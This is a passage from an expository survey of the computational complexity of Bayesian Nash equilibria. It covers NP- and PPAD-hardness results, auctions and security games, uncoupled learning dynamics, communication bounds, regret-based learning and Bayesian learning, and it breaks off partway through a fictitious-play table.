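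With three or more players, the probabilities in an exact equilibrium can be irrational even if all the payoffs are fractions, so no algorithm can write them out in full as fractions or decimals. Etessami and Yannakakis defined the complexity class FIXP for exact problems of this kind and proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. Shimizu notes that finding an exact equilibrium is also FIXP-complete in a model of Bayesian first-price auctions.

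### Equilibria without randomization

In an ordinary two-player game, one can look for a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomizes, by checking each cell of the payoff table. Private information makes this much harder. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a Bayesian game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, even with only two players in identical positions, equally likely combinations of types, and payoffs that do not depend on types.

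They start from the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. Suppose that a town can afford *k* fire stations, and that each possible site reaches only some of its districts. Can it choose *k* sites that together reach every district? Conitzer and Sandholm turn any question of this form into a game between two players with *k* types each. Every type names either a site or a district, with these payoffs:

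- A player who names a site gets 1, or 2 if the other player names a district that the site reaches.
- A player who names a district gets 3 if the other player names a site that does not reach it. If the other player names a site that does reach it, or names any district, the player loses 3*k*.

Suppose *k* sites together reach every district, and each of a player's types names a different one of these sites. If the other player names a district, that player loses 3*k* with probability at least 1/*k* and otherwise gains at most 3, so the average payoff is below zero. Naming a site earns 1, so both players using these *k* sites in this way is an equilibrium.

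Now suppose no *k* sites cover every district. Then the sites named by one player's types always leave some district uncovered, and the other player could earn 3 by naming that district. Conitzer and Sandholm also rule out pure equilibria in which some type names a district. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when *k* stations can cover the town, so a fast test for pure equilibria would solve every set-cover problem quickly.

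Types matter in this game only because a player with *k* types can spread its play over up to *k* actions without randomizing. They carry no information about payoffs or about the other player.

Conitzer and Sandholm also studied two-player games without private information that may have several equilibria. Deciding whether such a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, as Gilboa and Zemel had already proved. Deciding whether a player takes a particular action in any equilibrium is also NP-hard, so a player may be unable to find out quickly even whether an action could be part of its equilibrium strategy.

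Finding a pure equilibrium can remain hard even if players accept small mistakes. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is one in which no type can gain more than ε on average by switching actions. Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč proved in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) that finding a pure 0.004-approximate equilibrium is NP-hard, even in games that are certain to have an exact pure equilibrium.

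The proof uses the problem of coloring the points of a network with three colors so that linked points get different colors. Each player's type is a point. With probability 4/5 the players get two linked points, and with probability 1/5 they both get the same point. Each player names a color and chooses heads or tails. Both earn 1 if they name the same color for the same point, or different colors for linked points. Otherwise, they play a version of matching pennies with their choices of heads or tails. The stakes differ between links so that a type's gains and losses from switching between heads and tails can never cancel out.

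If the network has a valid coloring, both players can follow it and always earn 1. If it has none, some pair of types must play matching pennies, and at least one type can gain 0.004 or more by switching between heads and tails.

This proof depends on strong correlation between the types. For independent types, Austrin and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a pure approximate equilibrium whenever an exact one exists. Every type of a player then has the same belief about the rival's type, so the algorithm can guess what a small sample of the rival's types do and use this to estimate the value of each action for all of the player's own types. The running time is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any fixed power of the game's size but much more slowly than the number of strategies.

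### Approximate equilibria with randomization

Even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to find when players may randomize. Aviad Rubinstein's *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2016) shows that, for some constant ε above zero, finding an ε-approximate Bayesian Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players with 14 actions each and no limit on the number of types.

Rubinstein uses types to represent players, which reverses Selten's idea. The proof starts with a polymatrix game whose many players form two groups. Each player has two actions and interacts with at most three players from the other group. Rubinstein proves that finding an approximate equilibrium of such games is PPAD-complete, then constructs a two-player game in which each player represents one group. Chance picks a pair of original players who interact, and each of the two new players learns which member of its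 group it is acting for.

Rubinstein's model has the extra actions because a player's payoff depends on both players' actions but only on its own type. The actions must therefore reveal enough about whom each player represents to distinguish that member from others who share a partner with it. A member has at most three partners, each with at most two other partners, so there are at most six such others, and seven labels are enough. Each player chooses one of seven labels together with one of two actions, which makes 14 possibilities, and earns nothing if the label is wrong.

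Two-player games without private information are probably easier to solve approximately. For any fixed ε, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of such a game in quasi-polynomial time. Rubinstein therefore thinks it unlikely that anyone will prove the problem PPAD-hard. With private information, a two-player game can represent a game with many players.

Rubinstein did not say how large the constant is. In *PURE-CIRCUIT*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) point out that the value implied by the proof would be extremely small. The result therefore did not rule out a fast algorithm that brings every player within 0.001 of its best payoff, which they think would probably be "more than enough for most practical needs". They proved that, in polymatrix games with two actions per player, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε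 below about 0.088.

In October 2026 Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos approached the problem from the other side. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a 0.191-approximate Bayesian Nash equilibrium for two players with two actions per type. It first turns the types into separate players and then, in effect, does the following:

- All types start out undecided, and an undecided type may take either action with any probability from 0.191 to 0.809.
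- If one action is at least as good for a type whatever the undecided rival types do within these limits, the algorithm has that type take it with probability 0.809.
- This may settle the choice for other types, so the algorithm checks them again until nothing changes.
- Any types that are still undecided take each action with probability one half.

The number 0.191 comes from balancing two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that a decided type takes its worse action. Since payoffs run from 0 to 1, this lowers the type's expected payoff by at most *p*.

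For an undecided type, let *c* be the difference between its two expected payoffs when all undecided rivals mix evenly, and let *s* be the most that those rivals could change this difference in either direction. Payoffs between 0 and 1 imply that |c| + s ≤ 1. The type is undecided because its rivals could still make either action the better one while keeping their probabilities between *p* and 1 − *p*, which limits their effect to (1 − 2p)s. Therefore |c| ≤ (1 − 2p)s, and combining this with the first inequality gives

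|c| ≤ (1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

A player who mixes evenly loses half of |c|, which is at most (1 − 2p) / (4(1 − p)). This bound equals p when p = (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191.

In the pricing game, low-cost firms are better off cutting whatever happens, so the algorithm has them cut with probability 0.809. An ordinary B then expects A to hold with a probability between 0.191 and 0.809, while an ordinary A expects B to hold with a probability between 0.191 and 0.5. An ordinary firm prefers to hold only if this probability is above one third, which lies inside both ranges, so the algorithm has both ordinary types toss a coin. No type loses more than about 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is well within the guarantee. But low-cost firms always cut in every exact equilibrium, and the coin toss gives an ordinary A no guidance on whether to hold or cut. Even if an ordinary A mistakenly cuts when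 it expects ordinary firms to hold, it loses only 0.5 out of a possible 4, or 0.125 on the same scale.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos compare their 0.191 with the hardness bound of 0.088, but Deligkas and colleagues proved that bound for polymatrix games. The reduction turns each two-player Bayesian game into a polymatrix game, so fast algorithms for polymatrix games also work for Bayesian games. The hardness bound does not automatically apply to Bayesian games, because the hard polymatrix games might not correspond to any two-player Bayesian game with two actions per type.

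A weaker goal is for most players to choose nearly best responses. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that even this is PPAD-hard in polymatrix games if the fraction of exceptions is small enough. In October 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript, generated by one of its models, that offers a proof of one version of the conjecture. The problem can be easier when more exceptions are allowed. If each player's payoff depends on at most two others and the number of actions is fixed, an algorithm by Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos quickly finds strategies that are exact best responses for nearly three quarters of the players in a large polymatrix game.

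### Auctions and security games

The equilibrium of the first-price auction solved earlier had a simple formula because the bidders' values were independent and followed the same distribution. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies bidders whose values may be correlated. With finitely many possible values and bids, deciding whether a pure Bayesian Nash equilibrium exists is NP-hard. Deciding whether an approximate pure equilibrium exists is also NP-hard if the permitted error shrinks as the auction grows.

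Earlier hardness results for this auction relied on less natural assumptions, such as bidders whose beliefs do not come from a common prior. *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (Chen and Peng, 2023) proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only three possible bids, but under a special tie-breaking rule. If tied bidders instead have equal chances of winning, the paper's algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed ε.

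Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also found cases with correlated values that are easier to solve. In these cases, values are affiliated, which roughly means that a higher value for one bidder makes higher values for the others more likely. A mixed equilibrium then always exists in which a bidder never bids less when their value is higher. If the bidders are also symmetric, or if their number is fixed, one can approximate an equilibrium in polynomial time. One method removes most of the possible bids, which introduces a small error but leaves a system of inequalities small enough to solve. For symmetric bidders, another method treats bids as continuous and uses Milgrom and Weber's exact 1982 formula.

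Such algorithms probably require affiliation or some other special structure. Shimizu cites a proof that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium of a first-price auction is PPAD-complete when bidders share a general correlated prior.

The equilibrium is even harder to compute when several items are sold at once. *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity* (Cai and Papadimitriou, 2014) studies auctions that sell each item separately but at the same time, to bidders who may care about combinations of items. Bidders bid on each item separately, so the number of possible bid combinations grows exponentially with the number of items.

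Cai and Papadimitriou proved that finding an exact Bayesian equilibrium of these auctions is hard for the class PP. This class contains all of NP, as well as questions about majorities, such as whether most ways of setting the variables in a logical formula make it true. Finding an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard if the permitted error is small enough. Other researchers had proved that these auctions perform well in equilibrium, but Cai and Papadimitriou doubt that rational bidders would reach one.

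For some simple Bayesian games, nobody knows how hard it is to find an equilibrium. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a game between a defender who has too few guards to cover every target and an attacker whose private type determines how much each target is worth to them. The defender chooses which targets to guard while the attacker chooses one to attack. With 20 targets and five guards, the defender has 15,504 possible choices, but a short list of payoffs describes the whole game.

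Conitzer asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of every such game. Conitzer and several colleagues have an algorithm that seems fast, but they cannot prove that it always is. They have proved that it is NP-hard to find the best randomized plan for the defender to commit to when the attacker can observe the plan. In ordinary two-player games, the best plan to commit to is easy to find, but a Nash equilibrium is hard to find.

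The choice among equilibria may be less of a problem in these games. Conitzer cites a 2026 result by the language model ChatGPT-6 Astra that, apart from exceptional cases, their equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if the defender follows one equilibrium and the attacker another, their strategies still form an equilibrium.

### Solving auctions numerically

Hardness results suggest that no algorithm is fast on every game of a certain kind, but the games people want to solve may be much easier.

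Numerical work on auctions gives this reply some support. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) represented each player's strategy as a neural network that takes what the player knows and returns an action, such as a bid. The program plays the game many times, drawing private information for all the players. It then adjusts each network to raise that player's average payoff against the others' current strategies, and repeats.

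Pieroth and colleagues first tried this on three kinds of games with known equilibria: auctions that sell objects one after another, contests with elimination rounds, and markets in which one firm sets its price before the others. The learned strategies approached the equilibria in all three.

They then dropped some of the assumptions that make such games solvable by hand and found approximate equilibria for players with correlated private information and for players who dislike risk, including in games for which nobody had derived an equilibrium. An analyst can explore new assumptions in minutes or hours, whereas Pieroth and colleagues estimate that deriving an equilibrium by hand usually takes months or years.

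Strategies can stop changing during learning without being in equilibrium, because a player might still gain from a very different strategy that was never tried. Checking for such gains takes only a few sums when the types and actions are finite and few. But in games with continuous types and actions there are infinitely many alternative strategies, and checking even an approximate equilibrium can be NP-hard. Pieroth and colleagues therefore built a separate program that divides information and actions into a grid, simulates many plays and estimates the most that any player could gain. They proved that the estimate's error shrinks as the grid becomes finer and the number of simulations grows, provided the players' actions do not change too abruptly with their information.

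This success is evidence only about particular games, because learning programs of this kind can cycle or behave chaotically in others. Researchers have only partly explained why the programs converge in auctions. Pieroth and colleagues also studied games with few stages and simple actions. They accept that the hardness results limit the size of the games that anyone can analyze, but they point out that most games in the literature are small. According to *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), which presents another numerical method, researchers do not know in general whether auctions with continuous values and bids have equilibria or how hard it would be to find them.

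The method also requires one analyst to simulate all the players. The program draws all the players' values from the joint distribution, calculates their payoffs and adjusts their strategies. A bidder who knew only their own payoff and had some beliefs about their rivals would have to guess the rest of the game before running it. If each player knows only their own payoffs, the players would have to communicate or learn from each other's behavior, which also has limits.

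Even bidders who all had the full model and the same program might not end up in equilibrium. In one standard model of sequential auctions, Pieroth and colleagues found new equilibria in which identical bidders follow different strategies, although economists usually assume that such bidders follow the same one. Two bidders who ran the program separately could therefore follow strategies from different equilibria, as the two firms in the pricing game could.

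## Whether adjustment and messages can lead players to equilibrium

Players who share the prior and know all the payoff functions can each, in principle, compute an equilibrium without exchanging messages, though the calculation may take a long time. Players who know only their own payoff function cannot do this calculation, so to reach an equilibrium of their game they must get the missing information from one another, either by sending messages or by playing repeatedly and watching what the others do.

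Most research on this question studies games without private types. These are Bayesian games with one type per player, so a method that led players to a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in every Bayesian game would have to work for them too. The limits found for methods in these games therefore also apply to Bayesian games whose players do not know each other's payoff functions.

### Uncoupled dynamics

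Suppose players repeatedly play a game and adjust their strategies. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a rule for adjusting play uncoupled if no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoff functions. A player may respond to everyone's current strategies and to its own payoffs. In the pricing game, firm A could react to B's price and to its own profits, but not to B's costs. Hart and Mas-Colell consider this a natural requirement because it is much easier to observe what other players do than why they do it.

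If players could adjust based on each other's payoffs, reaching equilibrium would be trivial. In a game with a single equilibrium, each player could use everyone's payoffs to find its own part of the equilibrium and move steadily toward it.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule of a broad kind leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium. One of their examples adapts a game by James Jordan. Three players sit in a circle and each shows heads or tails. Each wants to show the opposite of the next player and does not care what the previous player shows. Player *i* earns aᵢ for showing heads when the next player shows tails, 1 for showing tails when the next player shows heads, and nothing if the two match. a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all close to 1, and each player knows only its own value.

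Three players in a circle cannot all differ from the next one, so the game has no equilibrium without randomization. A player is willing to randomize only if heads and tails earn the same. If the next player shows heads with probability x, player i earns aᵢ(1 − x) from heads and x from tails, which are equal when x = aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ). So in the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with the probability that makes the previous player indifferent. If every aᵢ is 1, every player shows heads half the time. If a₃ is 1.1 and the others are 1, player 1 must show heads with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, while players 2 and 3 stay at one half.

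Player 1 does not know a₃, which leads to the following argument:

- A rule that leads to equilibrium must keep the players there once they arrive. If a₃ is 1.1, player 1 must therefore stay at 0.524 when the others are at one half.
- Player 1's payoff function is the same whether a₃ is 1.1 or 1. An uncoupled rule must therefore also keep player 1 at 0.524 when a₃ is 1, although its equilibrium probability is then one half.
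- Every probability near one half is player 1's equilibrium probability for some value of a₃. So when the others are at one half, player 1 never corrects a small deviation of its own.

In *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) extend the argument to games played with quantum states. They explain that a player cannot distinguish its own game from nearby games in which it should play a different strategy.

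The same is true of players 2 and 3, and this makes the equilibrium unstable. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the players' small deviations from one half. Near the equilibrium, a smooth rule changes each deviation at a rate that is roughly a weighted sum of all three. The nine weights form a 3 × 3 matrix, and the real parts of its eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of deviation grow or shrink. Hart and Mas-Colell require all of these rates to be negative, so that every small deviation dies out. But the sum of the rates equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which are the weights each player gives to its own deviation. These weights are all zero, so the rates cannot all be negative.

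For example, suppose each player lowers its probability of heads when the next player shows heads too often, and raises it when the next player shows heads too rarely:

d₁′ = −d₂, d₂′ = −d₃, d₃′ = −d₁,

where d₁′ is the rate at which d₁ changes. This seems sensible for players who want to mismatch. If all three start with the same deviation, they do return to one half. But if the deviations sum to zero, such as 0.02, −0.01 and −0.01, they move in a widening spiral and double in size about every 1.4 units of time.

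### Games and rules that escape the theorem

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on the players' current strategies. It does not assume that players try to increase their payoffs. Economists had known since Lloyd Shapley's work in 1964 that many rules in which players move toward better responses fail in some games. All of those rules were uncoupled, and Hart and Mas-Colell showed that this restriction on information is enough to cause the failure.

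"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" contrasts its theorem with Aumann and Brandenburger's result that rational players are in equilibrium if they know their own payoffs and what the others will do. An uncoupled rule can use exactly this information, yet it may not lead to equilibrium, because the players all adjust at once and each responds to strategies that are already changing.

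Uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in some classes of games. These include two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. In a zero-sum game, a player can deduce its rival's payoffs from its own. The quantity game with two firms can be solved by elimination, and each firm can respond to its rival's last output without knowing the rival's costs. If both firms respond this way and have no costs, two firms that start at 6 will next produce 3, then 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125, approaching the equilibrium output of 4.

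The theorem also does not apply to rules that keep track of more than the current strategies. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study rules with extra internal variables, which a player can use to forecast its payoffs from recent changes. In the mismatch game above, suppose each player responds to what the next player's probability will be one unit of time from now if it keeps changing at its current rate. If the players can estimate this rate accurately, the deviations that doubled every 1.4 units of time will halve instead.

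But the right forecast depends on the game. If the payoffs were only 40 percent as large and the players reacted 40 percent as strongly, the same forecast would be too short and the deviations would grow again. Toonsi and Shamma prove more generally that if an equilibrium is isolated and uses every action with positive probability, some rule of the kind they study leads players to it from nearby starting points, but every such rule fails in some rescaled mismatch game. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2025), they also construct pairs of games where no single rule can work in both. A player who does not know the others' payoffs cannot tell which of the two games it is in.

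Some equilibria also require adjustment rules that would be strange in other circumstances. One example is the mixed equilibrium of a two-action coordination game, such as the pricing game's equilibrium in which each firm holds with probability one third. Toonsi and Shamma show that the rules they study can settle there only if the rules' internal variables are unstable by themselves, and they doubt that such a rule is a reasonable model of learning.

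Reaching equilibrium in every game may be difficult even for players who know all the payoffs. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that no known rule is easy to compute at each step and converges to a Nash equilibrium in all games from all starting points. Convergent rules exist for almost all games. The simplest is to choose an equilibrium and move straight toward it, but computing one step of that rule is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a convergent rule with easy steps can exist only if P = PPAD, which would mean that a polynomial-time algorithm could find a Nash equilibrium of any two-player game. The conjecture is bold because it applies even to rules that take exponentially many steps.

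### Searching at random

Players can do more if they randomize. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), players act in rounds, see what everyone did, and know only their own payoffs. If the game has a pure equilibrium, they are certain to reach one eventually if they all follow the same rule. A player repeats its action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random.

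If the players repeat a combination of actions that is not an equilibrium, at least one of them is not best responding and will pick an action at random, so the combination eventually changes. If they repeat an equilibrium, everyone is best responding and nobody changes their action again. No player can recognize an equilibrium alone, but the repetition lets them all test their own actions at the same time.

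Players who remember only the last round are not guaranteed to reach equilibrium. A player who is already best responding has to repeat the same action, because the current actions might be the game's only equilibrium. In one of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples, three players play a mismatch game with a third action, and the only pure equilibrium is for all of them to choose it. From some starting points, only one player at a time is free to change actions, so the three never all choose the third action together.

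If a game has only mixed equilibria, players can use longer memories to search for a repeating cycle of actions. Each player checks whether the frequencies of its own actions in the cycle are nearly a best response to the frequencies of the others' actions. This search leads to an approximate equilibrium.

But this search is slow. Suppose ten players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium. They choose it by chance about once in 1,024 rounds and must then choose it by chance again in the next round, so the search takes about a million rounds on average. With 20 players it takes about a trillion. Players cannot speed it up by ruling out bad actions, because merely refusing to take the currently worst action can prevent convergence, as Hart and Mas-Colell point out. In the mismatch game, each player has only two actions, so players who avoid the worse one always best respond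 to the last round and never settle.

### How much the players must communicate

A cleverer procedure might be much faster. One way to find out is to measure how much information the players must exchange. Suppose Alice and Bob each have N actions and know only their own payoffs. They can send any messages and have unlimited computing power. The communication complexity of finding an equilibrium is the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case to find one with high probability.

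This number also limits how fast any uncoupled process can reach equilibrium. Alice and Bob could simulate the process by announcing their actions each round, which takes about log₂ N bits each. Each needs only their own payoffs and the earlier announcements to work out their next action. If the process reached equilibrium in R rounds, they would exchange about 2R log₂ N bits. So if finding an equilibrium takes at least B bits, the process must take at least about B/(2 log₂ N) rounds.

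Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, credit Conitzer and Sandholm with this observation and use it to show that uncoupled processes can be very slow. They prove that, for some constant ε > 0, two players with N actions each must exchange at least N^ε bits to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. For *n* players with two actions each, the bound is 2^(εn) bits, even if a fraction ε of the players may act however they like. These bounds do not rely on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ PPAD, because they count only the bits exchanged and not the players' computation.

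The proof starts from the standard example of a PPAD problem, following a line of arrows to its end. Babichenko and Rubinstein divide the information about the arrows between Alice and Bob so that neither can follow the line alone. They then construct a continuous function *f* whose approximate fixed points, where *f*(x) is close to x, all reveal the end of a line. In the game, Alice does best by copying Bob's point, and Bob does best by choosing *f*(x), where x is Alice's point. In an approximate equilibrium, Bob's point must be close to both x and *f*(x), so x is an approximate fixed point and reveals the end of a line.

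Bob's payoffs can depend only on his own information, but *f* also depends on Alice's. Alice and Bob must therefore announce the relevant arrows as part of their actions, and they earn more for announcing them correctly.

Checking an equilibrium takes far less communication than finding one. If someone proposed an approximate equilibrium, Alice and Bob would each need only one bit to report whether they could gain more than ε by switching.

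Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised the lower bound for two players from N^ε to almost N². This is close to the highest possible value, because Alice could send Bob her table of N² payoffs and let him compute an equilibrium. With 1,000 actions per player, that is a million payoffs, and in the hardest large games no method can do much better. The bound holds only for small errors, though. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the players accept an error of 0.382, the number of bits they need to exchange grows only like a power of log N.

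*Communication Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Player Games* (Ganor and Karthik C. S., 2017) proves a similar result directly for Bayesian Nash equilibrium. With N actions and T types, finding an approximate equilibrium takes a number of bits at least proportional to N × T, provided the permitted error is at most 1/(16N²). Even if the number of actions is fixed, the players must therefore communicate more as the number of types grows. The proof starts with two people who each have a list and know that exactly one item is on both. Finding that item takes a number of bits proportional to the length of the lists. The proof turns the lists into payoffs for a game whose equilibrium reveals the shared item, then divides this game into smaller ones, one for each type, and gives both players the same type every time.

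### Correlated equilibrium and regret

Players with only local information can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium much more easily. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately recommends to each player its own action. No player can gain by deviating, given what its recommendation implies about the others' actions. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, gives the example of a traffic signal, which shows green in one direction and red in the other.

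If μ(a) is the probability of the combination of actions a, then μ is a correlated equilibrium if

Σ μ(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ μ(a) uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)

for every player *i* and every rule φ that replaces recommended actions with others, such as "show tails whenever told to show heads". A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

In the mismatch game with all three numbers equal to 1, a mediator could choose at random among the six combinations in which the players do not all show the same side, then tell each player which side to show. If player 1 hears "heads", the combination is heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads or heads-tails-tails. Player 2 shows tails in two of these three cases, so player 1 should follow the recommendation. The same reasoning applies to every player and recommendation. Each player earns 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 in the Nash equilibrium.

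When players repeat a game, their shared history can coordinate them without a mediator. A player's swap regret is the most it could have gained in past rounds by applying some replacement rule φ to its own actions. Let μ be the frequency with which each combination of actions has occurred. A player's average swap regret is the largest amount by which the right side of the inequality above exceeds the left. If every player's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria.

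A player can calculate its regret from its own payoffs and the others' actions, so this kind of learning is uncoupled. Fujii cites an algorithm by Blum and Mansour whose total swap regret over R rounds grows no faster than √(R N log N), so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives a method that needs far fewer rounds in large games, because for any fixed error the number of rounds grows only like a power of log N. The number of bits that two players must exchange to reach an approximate correlated equilibrium also grows only like a power of log N, while an approximate Nash equilibrium can take almost N² bits.

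Convergence here is weaker than in Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem. The frequencies approach a set of equilibria, but the players may keep changing their actions and never settle on one equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously suggest a "Coordination Conservation Law", that there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it. A Nash equilibrium requires players to act independently, so the coordination would have to come from the process, and an uncoupled rule restricts that process.

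Many learning algorithms meet a simpler standard called no external regret. It requires only that, in the long run, a player could not have done better by taking the same action in every round. The frequencies of the players' joint actions then approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation.

In two-player zero-sum games, this is enough to bring the players' average strategies to a Nash equilibrium. If each player has N actions, the optimistic Hedge algorithm brings the averages to within an error of order (log N)/R after R rounds. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that no deterministic learning rule can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

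### No-regret learning with private information

*No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) applies this approach to games such as online advertising auctions, where bidders meet many times and their values vary. It treats each type as a separate player, as Selten did, and assumes that types are drawn independently in every round. Each type learns from its own results and has no external regret in the long run.

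The players do not need to know the distribution of types or anyone else's payoffs. It is enough for each to observe its own payoff after every round. Hartline and colleagues prove that play almost surely approaches the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria. In these, the whole profile of strategies s may be random, and the players' strategies may be correlated. For every type tᵢ and every fixed action aᵢ′,

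E[uᵢ(s(t), tᵢ) | tᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(aᵢ′, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), tᵢ) | tᵢ].

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium satisfies the same condition and also requires the players' strategies to be independent. The strategies of no-regret learners need not be independent, because the learners all respond to the same history and their bids may rise and fall together.

The outcome can still be good for the players as a group. Hartline and colleagues show that in first-price auctions, no-regret learners achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the highest possible total welfare, which includes the seller's revenue.

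Fujii objects that the coarse concept is usually an unnatural description of rational play, because it assumes that players follow a recommendation once they have heard it, even if they would gain by doing something else. Fujii prefers communication equilibrium, in which players report their types to a mediator, who then recommends actions. In equilibrium, no player can gain by lying about its type, ignoring the recommendation, or doing both.

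Fujii shows that play approaches a communication equilibrium, even without a mediator, if every player's average "untruthful swap regret" shrinks to zero. For a low-cost firm in the pricing game, this regret measures how much more it could have earned by doing what its strategy prescribes for an ordinary firm, possibly with some of those actions replaced by others. Fujii also gives an efficient algorithm for minimizing this regret.

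*The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2024) gives an uncoupled learning method that reaches an approximate correlated equilibrium of a Bayesian game in a number of rounds that does not depend on the number of types. The method runs a separate learning algorithm for each type and combines the results, rather than treating each complete strategy as one action. Each round still involves a choice for every type, so the method does not contradict Ganor and Karthik's bound, which in any case applies to Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

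Under some conditions, the Bayesian Nash equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium that learners can approach. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) studies standard forms of the first-price auction and the all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. It finds that the Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium is unique if all bidders use the same smooth bidding rule, bidding more for higher values. The Bayesian Nash equilibrium has this form, so the two coincide. Without this restriction, first-price auctions can have other coarse correlated equilibria for some distributions of values, and bidders with no regret might approach one of those instead.

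## Whether Bayesian learners reach equilibrium by playing repeatedly

A Bayesian player starts with a belief about how the other player will behave throughout the game, plays a best response to it, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. The learning rules in the previous section did not require players to have such beliefs.

### Learning to predict the other player

Suppose two players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees every action, and values later payoffs less than earlier ones. A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that gives an action, or a probability mix of actions, after every possible history of play. For example, a firm's strategy might be to hold its price until its rival cuts, then cut forever. Each player's belief is a probability distribution over the other player's strategies.

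In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that their beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. More exactly, each player's belief must give positive probability to any set of infinite action sequences that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies. The survey article *Belief Learning* explains that this condition holds if each player gives the other's actual strategy positive probability, however small, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth.

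Suppose player 1 gives player 2's actual strategy a probability of 1/1,000. Any sequence of actions by player 2 is then at most 1,000 times as likely under that strategy as under player 1's overall belief. This ratio would grow without limit if player 1 kept predicting noticeably worse than someone who knew the strategy, so player 1's predictions must become almost as good as that person's. If both players predict accurately and best respond to their predictions, they play almost as they would in an equilibrium.

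But this is an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can have many equilibria when players are patient, because each can reward or punish the other later. The players also learn only about situations that arise. A firm might hold its price forever because it wrongly believes that a cut would start a price war, and it would never discover its mistake. *Belief Learning* explains that the firms' actual play still matches that of some equilibrium, although their full strategies may not form an equilibrium.

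*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which the condition holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each believes the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect. This is a strategy of the same kind, so each player has given some probability to what the other does. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If the players also thought the other might copy their last action, a best response could fall outside the strategies they consider, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

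### An example without a grain of truth

Suppose two players choose left or right in every round, and both earn 1 if they match and nothing if they don't. Each believes that the other chooses left with some fixed but unknown probability. Each therefore predicts the other's next action from how often the other has chosen each action so far, plus initial counts that represent its prior. Game theorists call this fictitious play.

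Suppose player 1 starts with counts of 1 for left and 1.5 for right, and player 2 starts with 1.5 for left and 1 for right. Each player chooses the action with the higher count.

| Round | Player 1's counts (left, right) | Player 1 plays | Player 2's counts (left, right) | Player 2 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.5 | Right | 1.5, 1 | Left |
| 2 | 2, 1.5 | Left | 1.5, 2 | Right |
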